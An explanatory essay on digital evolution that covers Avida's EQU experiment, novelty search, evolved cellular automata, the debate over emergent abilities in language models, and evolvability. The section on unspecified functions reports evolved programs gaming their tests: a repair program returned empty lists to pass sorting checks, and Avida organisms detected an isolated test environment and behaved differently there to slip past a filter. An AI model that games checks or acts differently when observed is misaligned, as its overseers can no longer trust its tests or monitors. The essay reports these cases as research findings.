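The middle row pools results from all 36 ways of removing one or two of the eight simpler rewards, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved in at least one population for every combination. The overall success rate fell from 46 to 34 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The failure of the EQU-only populations was not due to chance or a lack of attempts. They tested an average of 21.5 million genotypes each, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned rewards, because their genomes stayed smaller and they reproduced faster. Even so, they tested almost none of the 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible genomes of 50 instructions.

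### How one population reached EQU

In one population, Lenski and colleagues traced the whole line of descent. EQU appeared at step 111, counting as a step each birth at which the offspring differed genetically from its parent. Of these steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. *Supplementary Information for Nature article by Lenski, Ofria, Pennock & Adami* (2003) lists every genome along the way. The line gained NAND at step 17 and lost it at step 20, through a mutation that produced the more valuable OR_N. It lost NOT and gained AND at step 40, then lost AND and gained NOR at step 56. It later regained the lost functions, and by step 109 it performed seven of the eight functions simpler than EQU. It acquired the eighth, XOR, which is EQU with every bit reversed, only after EQU.

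EQU evolved partly from code that was already used for simpler functions. The first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and when the researchers disabled them one at a time, they found that 35 were necessary for EQU. Of those 35, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions. The line had acquired 27 of the 35 since the ancestor, and all but one of these were in place before EQU first worked. A single mutation could complete the function only because the rest of the necessary code had already evolved.

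At step 110, just before EQU appeared, a harmful mutation disabled NAND and cut fitness to 0.49 of the parent's. Only two organisms ever had this genotype. At step 111, another mutation produced EQU and disabled AND, which multiplied fitness by 32/4 = 8 and brought it to about 3.9 times its level before step 110. EQU depended on the harmful mutation, since it disappeared when the researchers reversed that mutation in the organism that performed EQU. Five of the 23 successful populations had a harmful mutation immediately before the step that produced EQU, and in three of them EQU depended on it.

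Barton and Zuidema found this less surprising than it may seem, and gave a rough formula for how often it should happen. A mutation that lowers fitness by a fraction *s* persists for about 1/*s* generations. If it arises at rate *μ*₁ and a second mutation that rescues it arises at rate *μ*₂, successful pairs accumulate at a rate of about *μ*₁*μ*₂/*s*. At step 110, *s* was 0.51, so the mutant's line would last about two generations. Avida miscopied 0.25 per cent of instructions and chose among 25 replacements, so any particular substitution had a 1 in 10,000 chance per copy. The mutant's line therefore had a chance of about 1 in 5,000 of acquiring one specific rescuing mutation before it died out. With thousands of organisms and thousands of generations, such events will happen from time to time. In most real organisms, Barton and Zuidema argue, mutation rates at any one site are too low for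 selection to pick up many such pairs. They mention exceptions, such as RNA molecules in which one base changes and the base it pairs with changes soon afterwards.

The reversal shows that one line needed its harmful mutation, but that population may have had other routes to EQU. In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution* (2013), Covert, Lenski and colleagues therefore compared ordinary Avida populations with populations in which they disallowed all harmful mutations. The ordinary populations reached higher fitness. Covert has since said that harmful mutations that turn out to be useful are extremely rare, and that no one can predict which ones they will be.

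### Did the designers build in the result?

Lenski and colleagues chose a function, EQU, that organisms could build from simpler ones, and they rewarded the simpler ones too. They expected some readers to say that they had "stacked the deck". They answered that evolutionary theory requires exactly this arrangement, and that EQU never evolved when the simpler functions were not rewarded.

The control runs are a good answer to one version of the objection, that the designers had laid out a path to EQU. The designers did not specify which of the eight simpler functions had to be present, and each was missing from the parent of the first EQU organism in at least one population. Nor did they specify the number of steps to EQU, which ranged from 51 to 721, or the number of instructions it needed, which ranged from 17 to 43.

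However, the control runs don't show where the rewards come from. Avida's developers judge the difficulty of a task by the number of *nand* operations it takes (Devosoft, *Design of Logic Environments*), and in the EQU experiment the reward doubled with each additional operation. In nature, useful intermediate functions may not exist, and if they do, their benefits may not be proportional to their difficulty. The experiment also didn't test any cases between removing two of the simpler rewards and removing all eight, so it can't show how few rewarded functions would be enough for EQU to evolve.

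The size of the rewards also matters. In *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, Nelson and Sanford (2011) ran Avida 20 times without rewards. Mutation alone produced each of the seven simplest functions at some point, but never XOR or EQU. Nelson and Sanford then rewarded all nine functions equally. When each function raised fitness by 25 per cent, an average of 5.8 functions spread to at least half the population. At 7.5 per cent or less, none did. Avida's smallest default reward doubles fitness, a far larger increase than most helpful mutations produce in nature.

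Nelson and Sanford conclude that selection stops working when a mutation's advantage is below a certain threshold. But that threshold depends on the system, and in their runs each offspring carried 0.85 mutations on average, which kept destroying whatever had evolved. They cite an experiment in which a mutation with an advantage of only 1.4 per cent took over a population of *E. coli* within 2,000 generations. I think their results are a good reason not to use Avida's default settings to estimate how fast complexity evolves in nature, but a much weaker reason to doubt that natural selection can act on small advantages.

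Nelson and Sanford also call Avida's rewards "stair step active information", a phrase they take from William Dembski and Robert Marks. Dembski, Marks and Winston Ewert advocate intelligent design, the view that life's complexity comes from a designer. They use "active information" for whatever makes a search better than blind guessing. *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them*, a 2015 critique on The Panda's Thumb, accepts the theorems about active information but disputes what follows from them. Its simple model shows that once organisms reproduce and their genotypes differ in fitness, evolution finds fitter genotypes far more effectively than guessing does. The theorems don't show that such a system needs a designer to set it up.

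People set up the rewards in Avida, so the experiment supports the conditional claim that mutation and selection can build a harder function if simpler ones are useful in themselves and share parts with it. To show that a particular organ evolved this way, biologists need evidence that its intermediate forms were useful.

### Deceptive objectives and novelty search

When only EQU earned a reward, selection had nothing to guide it towards EQU. A score can also guide a search in the wrong direction. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call a problem *deceptive* if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the score won't reach the objective in a reasonable time. Their example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when a person tries to pull their fingers out. To get free, the person first has to push their fingers further in, which looks like a step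 backwards.

In one experiment, a simulated robot must find its way through a maze to a goal. It has sensors for walls and for the direction of the goal, and a small neural network controls its movements. A program called NEAT evolves the network, starting with simple networks and adding units and connections over the generations. The obvious way to score a robot is by its distance from the goal when time runs out. But the maze has dead ends close to the goal, and a robot in one of them scores better than a robot that has covered the first half of the correct route.

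*Novelty search* drops this score and rewards robots for behaving differently from earlier ones. The novelty of a behaviour *x* is its average distance from the *k* most similar behaviours, *μ*₁ to *μ*ₖ:

*ρ*(*x*) = [dist(*x*, *μ*₁) + … + dist(*x*, *μ*ₖ)]/*k*

The program looks for these neighbours in the current population and in a stored list of behaviours that were unusually novel when they first appeared. In the maze, a robot's behaviour is the place where it stops, and the distance between two behaviours is the squared distance between those places. With *k* = 2, a robot that stops 3 and 5 units from its two nearest neighbours scores (9 + 25)/2 = 17. One that stops in a crowded corner, 1 unit from each of its two nearest neighbours, scores 1. Robots that stop in a dead end therefore score low once enough others have stopped there.

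Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on two mazes, allowing up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

| Basis of selection | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average, compared with 56,334 for selection for closeness to the goal. On the hard maze, selecting for closeness was no better than selecting at random. The article first gives the number of successes for closeness as 3, and later as 4. Novelty search also did better at teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Over 50 runs, its robots travelled 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for robots selected for distance. More than 40 per cent of the runs that selected for distance settled on gaits of fewer than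 four steps.

Novelty search performed about as well when Lehman and Stanley greatly increased the number of possible behaviours, by recording the robot's position 200 times per run instead of once, so that 400 numbers described each behaviour. But when they removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs, which was not significantly better than the 2 of 100 for selection by closeness. In the open space outside, a robot can always reach a new place by setting off in a slightly different direction, which teaches it nothing about mazes. So the number of measurements seems to matter less than how easily a robot can do something new without learning anything useful.

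Novelty search also depends on a good choice of what counts as different. For a maze, the robot's stopping place is a natural choice because the solution is itself a stopping place. When Lehman and Stanley described each behaviour only by the robot's distance from the goal, all points on a circle around the goal counted as the same, and novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. So the method has no goal but still uses the experimenter's knowledge of the task, as the no-free-lunch theorem would suggest. Lehman and Stanley add that the method does not improve a solution once it has found one, and suggest refining promising results with an ordinary search that has an objective. They expect difficulties with tasks such as classifying patterns, where nothing like walls or physics limits the possible behaviours.

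### Does complexity keep growing without a set goal?

Lehman and Stanley argue that a search for novelty should favour complexity in the long run, because there are only so many simple behaviours. They concede that the results may be dull, since robots with increasingly complicated networks could go on stopping in slightly different places for ever. Earlier researchers had sought continual innovation by building artificial worlds with no goal except survival. In Tierra, a forerunner of Avida, self-copying programs evolved parasites and then immunity to them, but researchers struggled to get Tierra and similar systems to keep producing new forms.

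Horiguchi and Sayama (2026), in *Hash Chemistry*, study the question in a family of simple models. In the latest version, each cell of a square grid is either empty or holds one of many types (1,000 in some of the experiments), and a connected group of occupied cells counts as an individual. The program picks two occupied cells at random and scores their groups with a *hash function*, a fixed calculation that turns any input into a random-looking number, so nobody chooses which groups score well. It then copies the higher-scoring group over the other one, and some cells die or mutate in the process. Because a hash function can score a group of any size, the model sets no upper limit on complexity. With 1,000 types, each extra cell multiplies the number of possible groups by at least 1,000.

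The outcome depended on the size of the grid. On grids up to 300 cells wide, groups still averaged only two or three cells after 20,000 steps. Yet new patterns kept appearing with no clear sign of levelling off, so novelty can continue without groups getting larger. On grids 320 to 400 cells wide, groups grew to thousands of cells on average in between 50 and 70 per cent of the runs, and a single giant group came to do nearly all the copying.

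Horiguchi and Sayama trace this growth to the way the program chooses contestants. It draws cells, so a group with more cells enters more contests. If 10,000 cells are occupied, a group of 3 has about a 0.06 per cent chance of entering a given contest, and a group of 300 has about a 6 per cent chance. Larger groups therefore get more opportunities to copy themselves, and grow larger still. Higher scores don't explain the growth, because on the larger grids average scores tended to fall as average size rose. On a small grid, the edges interrupt the growth by cutting off any part of a copy that extends past them. When the researchers joined opposite edges so that nothing was lost, giant groups took over in 29 of 30 runs, even on grids only 200 cells wide, and filled about 65 per cent of the space.

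Other rules produced more variety. On grids 100 cells wide, restricting contests to nearby groups tended to produce larger patterns. Another rule decided some contests by a single hash of both groups together. Under this rule, pattern A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, as in rock-paper-scissors, so no pattern beats all others. The number of different patterns was highest when this rule decided about 40 per cent of contests. When it decided all of them, patterns stayed small and simple.

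The location of the threshold near 300 cells is uncertain because it was estimated from ten runs per grid size. Horiguchi and Sayama also warn that size is only a simple stand-in for complexity. For EQU, researchers could disable instructions one by one and count how many the function needed. The patterns in Hash Chemistry perform no task, so researchers have no comparable way to tell whether a group of 80,000 cells is more complex than a group of three or only bigger.

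## What it means for a capability to emerge

Researchers often describe results like these as emergent, and they use the word in at least three ways. It can mean that a system does something nobody specified, or that a score rises abruptly after changing little for a long time. In the study of complex systems, it usually means a new level of organization, in which large-scale patterns form and a short description of them explains the system's behaviour better than a list of its parts does. A capability can fit one meaning and not another. EQU, for example, appeared abruptly, but the experimenters had written it into the environment as a task and left only the code that performed it unspecified.

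### Functions nobody specified

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of evolving programs that surprised the people running them. In many of these, the programs scored highly without doing what the experimenter wanted.

Peter Krcah wanted to evolve virtual creatures that jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures scored nearly ten times better than before, still without jumping. They had a heavy head on a long thin pole. At the start of the test they kicked off and fell head first, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air.

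GenProg evolves repairs for faulty software and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order.

The third case comes from Avida. Charles Ofria, one of its developers, wanted to stop organisms from evolving faster reproduction so that he could study their robustness to mutation separately. Whenever a mutation occurred, he measured the mutant's reproduction rate in an isolated test environment and deleted the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent. Rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they read those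 numbers. Ofria then randomized the inputs, and the organisms evolved to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test and could then reproduce faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates along each line of descent.

Selection worked correctly in all three cases. It favoured whatever met the written criterion, but the criterion left out something the experimenter had taken for granted. Anyone can check whether a function appears in the written criterion, but whether it is surprising depends on the observer, so Lehman and colleagues define surprise as part of the experimenter's subjective experience. They add that for many programs nobody can predict the result without running them, so even someone who knows every line of the code can be surprised.

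The collection contains the best stories selected from 90 submissions, so it can't show how often such things happen. An unspecified function also doesn't have to be complex, since returning an empty list is about the simplest thing a sorting program can do.

### Long plateaus and sudden jumps

Scores often jump even when the programmer has specified the fitness function exactly. *The Evolutionary Unfolding of Complexity* (Crutchfield and van Nimwegen, 1999) calls this pattern *epochal evolution*. Average fitness stays level for long periods, called epochs, separated by short bursts of improvement.

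One example is a small Royal Road function. Each string has 30 bits in three blocks of ten, and a block scores one point when all its bits are correct. The population has 250 strings, each bit mutates with probability 0.005, and there is no crossover. In one run, the first string with a complete block appeared around generation 20, the first with two around generation 60, and the first with all three around generation 170.

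The genotypes kept changing throughout, even during the plateau between generations 70 and 170, when most strings had two complete blocks. As with the random-mutation climber on R1, selection preserved the complete blocks but did not act on mutations in the unfinished one. There were about 250 × 10 × 0.005 = 12.5 of these *neutral* mutations per generation, or more than a thousand over the plateau. An unfinished block has 1,023 possible states, and only ten of them are a single flip away from completion. The population had to drift at random until one of its strings reached such a state and the right bit flipped.

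For most of the plateau, the number of correct bits in the unfinished block fluctuates around five, because nothing pushes it upwards. A finer measure that counted those bits would therefore still show a jump rather than a steady approach to the goal.

Van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Mitchell (1999), in *Statistical dynamics of the royal road genetic algorithm*, worked out the mathematics of this mechanism for a genetic algorithm that uses only mutation. Their 1998 working paper reports that the predictions agreed very well with simulations.

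A population can also stall because it sits on a local peak. In *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics*, van Nimwegen and Crutchfield (1999) compared the two causes. At a *fitness barrier*, every route to a fitter genotype passes through less fit ones. At an *entropy barrier*, a neutral route exists, but the population must search many equally fit genotypes to find it. They used a landscape with one peak, a target genotype several mutations away, and equally unfit genotypes everywhere else. The time to reach the target rose roughly exponentially with the number of mutations needed, but depended much less on how far fitness fell on the way. Crossing an entropy barrier was orders of magnitude faster than crossing a fitness barrier. They concluded that a stalled population most probably escapes along a neutral path or, failing that, across the narrowest valley, even if a wider one is shallower. The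 line of descent that led to EQU is consistent with this. Its last harmful mutation halved fitness, but the valley was only two mutations wide.

*Adaptive evolution on neutral networks* lists reports of epochal evolution in fossils, bacteria, transfer RNA structures and digital organisms. A chart of fitness looks much the same for either kind of barrier, so researchers have to look at the genotypes to tell them apart.

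### Evolved cellular automata

Completing a third block of ten bits raises the score abruptly, but the string is organized in the same way as before. *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, by Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das, describes the best-analysed case of a new level of organization. A cellular automaton is a collection of simple cells that all follow the same local rule. The experiments used 149 cells in a ring, each black or white. At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends on its own colour and those of its three nearest neighbours on either side. Seven cells can have 2⁷ = 128 colour patterns, so the rule is defined by a string of 128 bits, one for each pattern, which serves as the genotype.

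The task is to decide which colour most cells have at the start and to turn the whole ring that colour within 298 steps. An ordinary computer would count the cells, but no cell in the ring can do this because each has access to the colours of only seven cells. The obvious rule, under which each cell takes the majority colour among those seven, never succeeded in tests. It produces blocks of black and white whose borders stop moving.

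The genetic algorithm started with 100 random rules and scored each on 100 random starting patterns. It kept the best 20 unchanged, replaced the other 80 with offspring bred from those 20 by crossover and mutation, and repeated this for 100 generations. Crutchfield and colleagues ran it 300 times and found three strategies. They then tested the evolved rules on 10,000 harder patterns, in which the two colours were almost equally common. The table gives the results for one rule of each type.

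| Strategy | Runs | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always turn the same colour | 11 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Turn black unless there is a large white block, then spread it | 280 | 65.6% | 52.3% | 50.4% |
| Compare regions by means of moving boundaries | 9 | 77.5% | 74.0% | 72.8% |

The block-spreading rule treats a run of eight white cells as evidence that white is in the majority. This is reasonable in a ring of 149 cells, but in a longer ring such a run often occurs by chance, and the rule does hardly better than random guessing.

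The rule with moving boundaries first sorts the ring into black and white regions. The border stays still where black lies to the left of white, but where white lies to the left of black, a checkerboard pattern appears between them and grows by one cell per step in both directions. Suppose the white region is 20 cells wide and the black one 50. After 20 steps, the checkerboard has replaced the whole white region and is 40 cells wide. The black area beyond the former white region then spreads into the checkerboard at three cells per step, while the checkerboard's other edge keeps moving away at one cell per step. The black reaches that edge after another 20 steps, so the whole stretch is now black, the colour of the larger region. The same process happens all round the ring, between larger and larger regions.

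Crutchfield and colleagues call the boundaries particles, because each type has a fixed speed and each type of collision has a fixed result. A particle carries information about the place it came from, and a collision combines the information of two particles. This description also explains why some rules do worse. In another evolved rule, one edge of the growing pattern closes in on the far border at one cell per step and the other at half a cell per step, so the smaller region sometimes outlasts the larger one. That rule scored 64.1 per cent on 999 cells.

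To find out how much the particles explain, the researchers built models that contain only the particle types, their speeds, their collisions, and how often each type occurs once the regions have formed. The models omit the cells and the 128-bit rule. The researchers applied them to six rules from the best automaton's line of descent.

| Generation | Measured success on 149 cells | Success predicted from particles |
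|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 13 | 51.3% | 52.4% |
| 17 | 59.5% | 60.1% |
| 18 | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| 33 | 73.5% | 76.5% |
| 64 | 77.5% | 77.5% |

The largest error is 5.6 percentage points. The models take the initial frequencies of the particles from the real automata, so they don't explain how the regions form, but they account well for what happens afterwards. The 128 bits determine everything the automaton does, but nobody can learn how it finds the majority by reading them. In this sense the particles are a new level of organization, and this claim can be tested quantitatively.

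The checkerboard had no function when it first appeared. In generation 8, flipping the bits that sustain it changed neither the rule's fitness nor its success on the harder test. In generation 17, suppressing the checkerboard lowered success on that test from 59.5 to 54 per cent. Biologists call such a change of role *exaptation*. Each function that preceded EQU earned a reward, but the checkerboard persisted for generations without one.

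Only nine of the 300 runs found this kind of strategy. *Fitness landscape of the cellular automata majority problem* (2007) reports that researchers have since evolved better rules with genetic programming and with coevolution. The best rules known succeed on about 85 per cent of the hard 149-cell patterns, and mathematicians have proved that no rule of this type is right for every pattern at every ring size.

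The same line of descent also shows that the choice of test can affect the shape of a performance curve. Between generations 7 and 17, the score used for selection rose in steps from 0.50 to 0.61, 0.82 and 0.92. On the harder test, the same rules scored 50, 50, 51.3 and 59.5 per cent. The first set of scores suggests a breakthrough by generation 13, but the second shows almost no progress until later.

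### The dispute over language models

A similar question about measurement has divided researchers who study large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in huge amounts of text. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues defined the models' emergent abilities as those that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of the sums right and one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, but one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

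In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that such jumps may come from how researchers score performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their argument as follows. Scores on all-or-nothing measures such as exact match jump, while the probability the model gives to each correct token improves smoothly with model size. For example, if a task requires ten correct steps and errors at different steps are independent, a model with accuracy *p* per step has a *p*¹⁰ chance of answering correctly.

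| Accuracy per step | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Raising the accuracy per step from 0.50 to 0.70 adds less than three percentage points to the success rate, while the smaller increase from 0.80 to 0.95 adds 49. A pass mark makes the jump even sharper. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a benchmark that records only whether a score exceeds a threshold, while the score itself rises steadily with the logarithm of model size. The recorded result goes from 0 to 1 at a single point, although nothing special happens to the model there.

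This is a strong argument against the claim that such abilities are unpredictable, since anyone who had measured accuracy per step could have predicted the rise. The rise still matters, because a person who needs a correct sum gets little use from a model that is right 11 per cent of the time and much more from one that is right 60 per cent of the time.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and in the internal workings of models during training.

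Chance is one reason a capability can seem to emerge suddenly. A neural network's weights start at random values determined by a number called the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that on some tasks the outcomes for different seeds fall into two groups, success and failure, even under continuous measures of error. If every run ended with an accuracy of either 5 or 95 per cent, and the share of successful runs rose gradually from 10 per cent in small models to 60 per cent in large ones, average accuracy would rise gradually from 14 to 59 per cent. But a researcher who trained only one model of each size might see accuracy jump from 5 to 95 per cent.

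Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside the network. Standard language models contain many *attention heads*, each of which determines how much weight to give every earlier token when predicting the next one. The researchers examined Pythia models, whose developers saved copies throughout training, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. In one task the model had to continue a string it had already seen once. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did. The ability appeared at different times in different seeds, and on average it appeared earlier in larger models.

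In the plotted run, the probability of the correct token stayed very small and then shot up between one saved copy of the model and the next. At the same time, some attention heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to following a clear pattern, such as looking at the previous token. The researchers then took the 16 heads that each raised the probability most when changed alone, and forced them in the earlier copy to use the later copy's patterns. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the rest of the network had been nearly ready. The patterns were therefore enough to bring out the ability, though the model might also have been able to acquire it another way.

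A chart of probability can still exaggerate a jump, because a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 is hardly visible on it. Another of their experiments avoids this problem by tracking the training error. A small model saw 16 random bits and had to predict 16 more. Each output bit depended on whether three particular input bits contained an odd number of ones. Knowing only two of the three doesn't help, because the answer still depends on the third. The error stayed level for long stretches and fell sharply each time the model learned which inputs determined one of the outputs. When the researchers biased the model's attention towards the right inputs, it learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

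These jumps occur as a single model trains, while Wei and colleagues compared models of different sizes. The two are connected, because if larger models learn a pattern earlier and more reliably, then after a fixed amount of training the ability will tend to appear only in models above a certain size. This may not explain the jump in three-digit addition, since the model that showed it had over 400 times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model in the study.

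Averages can also hide jumps. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) describes many abrupt changes that disappear when researchers combine all the data into one error curve. If a model learns a thousand things suddenly but at different times, its average error falls smoothly. Like a jump in exact-match accuracy, a smooth error curve is therefore weak evidence of how suddenly a model learned each ability.

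### Which meanings evolved systems and language models share

Krakauer and colleagues think much of this dispute is irrelevant, because a jump is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Fluid dynamics describes water by a few bulk quantities and ignores the individual molecules, and it would be just as good an example of emergence if those quantities changed gradually. A program that works only when its last piece is in place will improve abruptly once it gets that piece, but they don't count this as emergence. By that standard, neither the appearance of EQU nor the completion of a block on a Royal Road was emergent.

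Krakauer and colleagues require evidence that a system has formed a simpler internal description of its task and that this description explains what the system does. The evolved automata come close to meeting this requirement, though Melanie Mitchell is an author of both the paper that sets it and the paper on the automata. The requirement is harder to meet for language models, because training adjusts every weight individually and draws on enormous amounts of structured text. A model could in principle acquire its abilities piece by piece, without any simpler organization, and behave the same way. One candidate for meeting the requirement is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, in which researchers found an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues regard the case as open, because another study described the representation as a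 large bag of heuristics and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose moves.

Evolved systems and language models both have functions that nobody specified. Nobody wrote arithmetic into the rule for predicting the next token, or a falling pole into Krcah's score. But the comparison is loose, because training text contains many worked sums, while Krcah's creatures had no examples of falling to copy. Krakauer and colleagues point out that the more information about the world language contains, the less surprising abilities like arithmetic are.

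Performance can rise abruptly in both genetic algorithms and neural networks trained by gradient descent, although the causes can differ. On the Royal Road, the population drifts at random until a rare mutation turns up. A network's performance may plateau because no partial solution reduces the error much, or only because the researcher used an all-or-nothing score.

A new level of organization is well established for cellular automata but only partly for language models. The attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues found explain behaviour at a level above single weights, and changing them changes what the model can do. But they cover only a handful of narrow tasks in fairly small models, and nobody has used them to predict success rates across a range of models, as researchers did with particle models for six generations of automata.

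## What evolvability is and how it is measured

Two organisms that perform the same functions and reproduce equally fast can still differ in evolvability, meaning that one's descendants acquire new functions more easily than the other's. Researchers have defined the term in several ways since the 1970s, and their measures sometimes rank the same organisms in opposite orders.

### How the definitions developed

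In 1959 Richard Friedberg tried to evolve working computer programs by mutating and selecting their code. The mutations scrambled the programs' behaviour so thoroughly that they couldn't adapt. In 1992 John Koza succeeded with genetic programming. Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, attribute the difference to how the genotype represented each program and how the operators changed it. They add that biologists rarely encounter this failure to adapt, because every organism they study descends from ancestors that evolved.

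Michael Conrad, a computer scientist, had been calculating since 1972 how the shape of a fitness landscape affects the speed of evolution. Suppose a population of size *A* needs *n* particular mutations, each with probability *p*, to move from one peak to another. If all of them must happen at once, the waiting time is proportional to 1/(*Apⁿ*). If each is acceptable on its own, the waiting time is less than about *n*/(*A*′*p*), where *A*′ is the smallest population along the way. With two mutations, a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and a constant population of ten billion, the wait is ten billion generations if the mutations must happen together. If they can happen separately, it is about two generations, plus the time each new form needs to spread.

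Conrad (1990), in *The geometry of evolution*, used "evolvability" to mean a structure's suitability for self-organization through variation and selection. Such a structure must have a reasonable probability of moving from one fitness peak to another through genetic variation, but it must also be stable enough to survive. These requirements conflict because extra components and interactions give the structure more directions in which to change, making a rising path between two peaks more likely, but also make stability less likely. Conrad's solution was redundancy, with many spare components that interact weakly, although he conceded that this makes the individual less efficient.

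Richard Dawkins came to the subject through his *biomorphs*, branching figures that a program draws from a short list of numbers that serve as genes. The program has no scoring rule. The user chooses which figures reproduce (Bullock, 2006). In *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite*, Dawkins recalls that adding seven genes to the original nine led him to the ideas in his late-1980s talk "The Evolution of Evolvability". Extra genes can let mutation produce new kinds of figure. If one gene sets the number of body segments, for example, a single mutation can add a whole segment with all its branches. According to *Emergent Morphology*, Dawkins described the origin of segmentation in real animals as a watershed.

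Altenberg (1994) defined evolvability as "the ability of a population to produce variants fitter than any yet ..." and connected this definition to the Price equation. Pavlicev and Wagner (2012) call this the first clear formalization of the idea. Wagner and Altenberg (1996) described evolvability as "the genome's ability to produce adaptive variants when acted upon by the genetic system", meaning by processes such as mutation and recombination. The variants don't have to be directed towards what the organism needs, but there must be some small chance that one of them is an improvement.

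Biologists now often use the word more broadly. Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues (2025), in *Evolvability*, define it as "the ability of organisms to produce and maintain heritable variation", whether or not the variation is useful. A population that already contains the best possible genotype has no evolvability by Altenberg's 1994 definition, because no variant can be fitter, but its evolvability may still be high by the definition of Pélabon and colleagues. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant has given the word another meaning, a mathematical one based on the theory of learning.

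### Fitness, mutation rate and the supply of improvements

Suppose genotypes A and B reproduce equally fast. Each has 100 equally likely single mutants, of which one is an improvement for A and five are improvements for B. If each genotype leaves 1,000 offspring per generation and 100 of them carry a mutation, A produces one improved offspring on average and B produces five. Measuring only how fast A and B reproduce would not reveal this difference.

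Doubling A's mutation rate gives it 200 mutated offspring, but only two improved ones. To match B, half of A's offspring would have to carry a mutation. Most mutations are harmful, so this would also damage many more offspring. If 60 of the 100 possible mutants are harmful for both genotypes, A would have 300 damaged offspring per generation, compared with 60 for B. The mutation rate determines how many mutants there are, but evolvability in Wagner and Altenberg's sense also depends on what the mutants are like. On the broader definition, a higher mutation rate itself increases evolvability because it produces more heritable variation.

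Wagner and Altenberg also distinguish *variation*, the differences that exist in a population now, from *variability*, the population's propensity to vary. They compare variability to solubility. A dry lump of sugar is soluble even though it isn't dissolving, and a population of identical clones may have high variability even though it has no variation yet. Evolvability depends on both. According to Pélabon and colleagues, existing variation matters most over a few generations, and the capacity to generate more matters in the long run.

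Learning changes what an individual does during its lifetime but not its genotype, so it adds nothing to the genetic variation that offspring inherit. It can still affect how fast a population evolves. Learning is a form of *plasticity*, the ability of one genotype to produce different phenotypes in different environments. Plasticity may slow evolution, because individuals that adjust well to a new environment are under less pressure from selection. It may also speed up evolution if genotypes that respond more strongly to the environment also respond more strongly to mutation.

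### The genotype–phenotype map and modularity

A's and B's mutants differ because the genotype–phenotype map turns similar mutations into different phenotypes. A map can make some phenotypes far more common than others. Martin, Camargo and Louis found in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* that random mutations produce certain biomorphs many orders of magnitude more often than others, and that the common ones tend to be simple. Selection can act only on biomorphs that appear, so a fitter but rarer one may lose out because it appears too late or never.

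The effect of a mutation can also depend on the current state of the trait. Pélabon and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers bred zebrafish for higher or lower heat tolerance. The response to selection was very lopsided, possibly because biochemical limits at high temperatures leave little room for improvement. If so, each gain in tolerance makes the next one smaller, and evolvability falls as tolerance rises.

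Another property of the map is *modularity*. A single gene often affects several traits, which biologists call pleiotropy. In a modular map, a gene's effects fall mainly on traits that serve the same function, so a mutation can improve one function without damaging the others. Suppose a mutation improves one trait but also alters ten unrelated ones, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of harm that outweighs the benefit. Only one such mutation in 1,024 would be an improvement overall, compared with one in two if the mutation altered just one unrelated trait.

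Wagner and Altenberg's main example is a fruit fly gene named *eyeless*. In 1995 Halder and colleagues activated it in the wrong parts of the body, and extra eyes grew on the flies' wings, legs and antennae. These eyes had a cornea, pigment and light-sensitive cells, and responded electrically to light. Changing one gene's activity changed where eyes grew but kept the arrangement of parts within each eye.

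Wagner and Altenberg argue that most modularity in animals arose by *parcellation*, in which an integrated whole loses some of the genetic links between its parts. Insect body segments, for instance, began as repeats of one another and later became specialized. Whether selection favoured parcellation because it made further evolution easier is a separate and disputed question.

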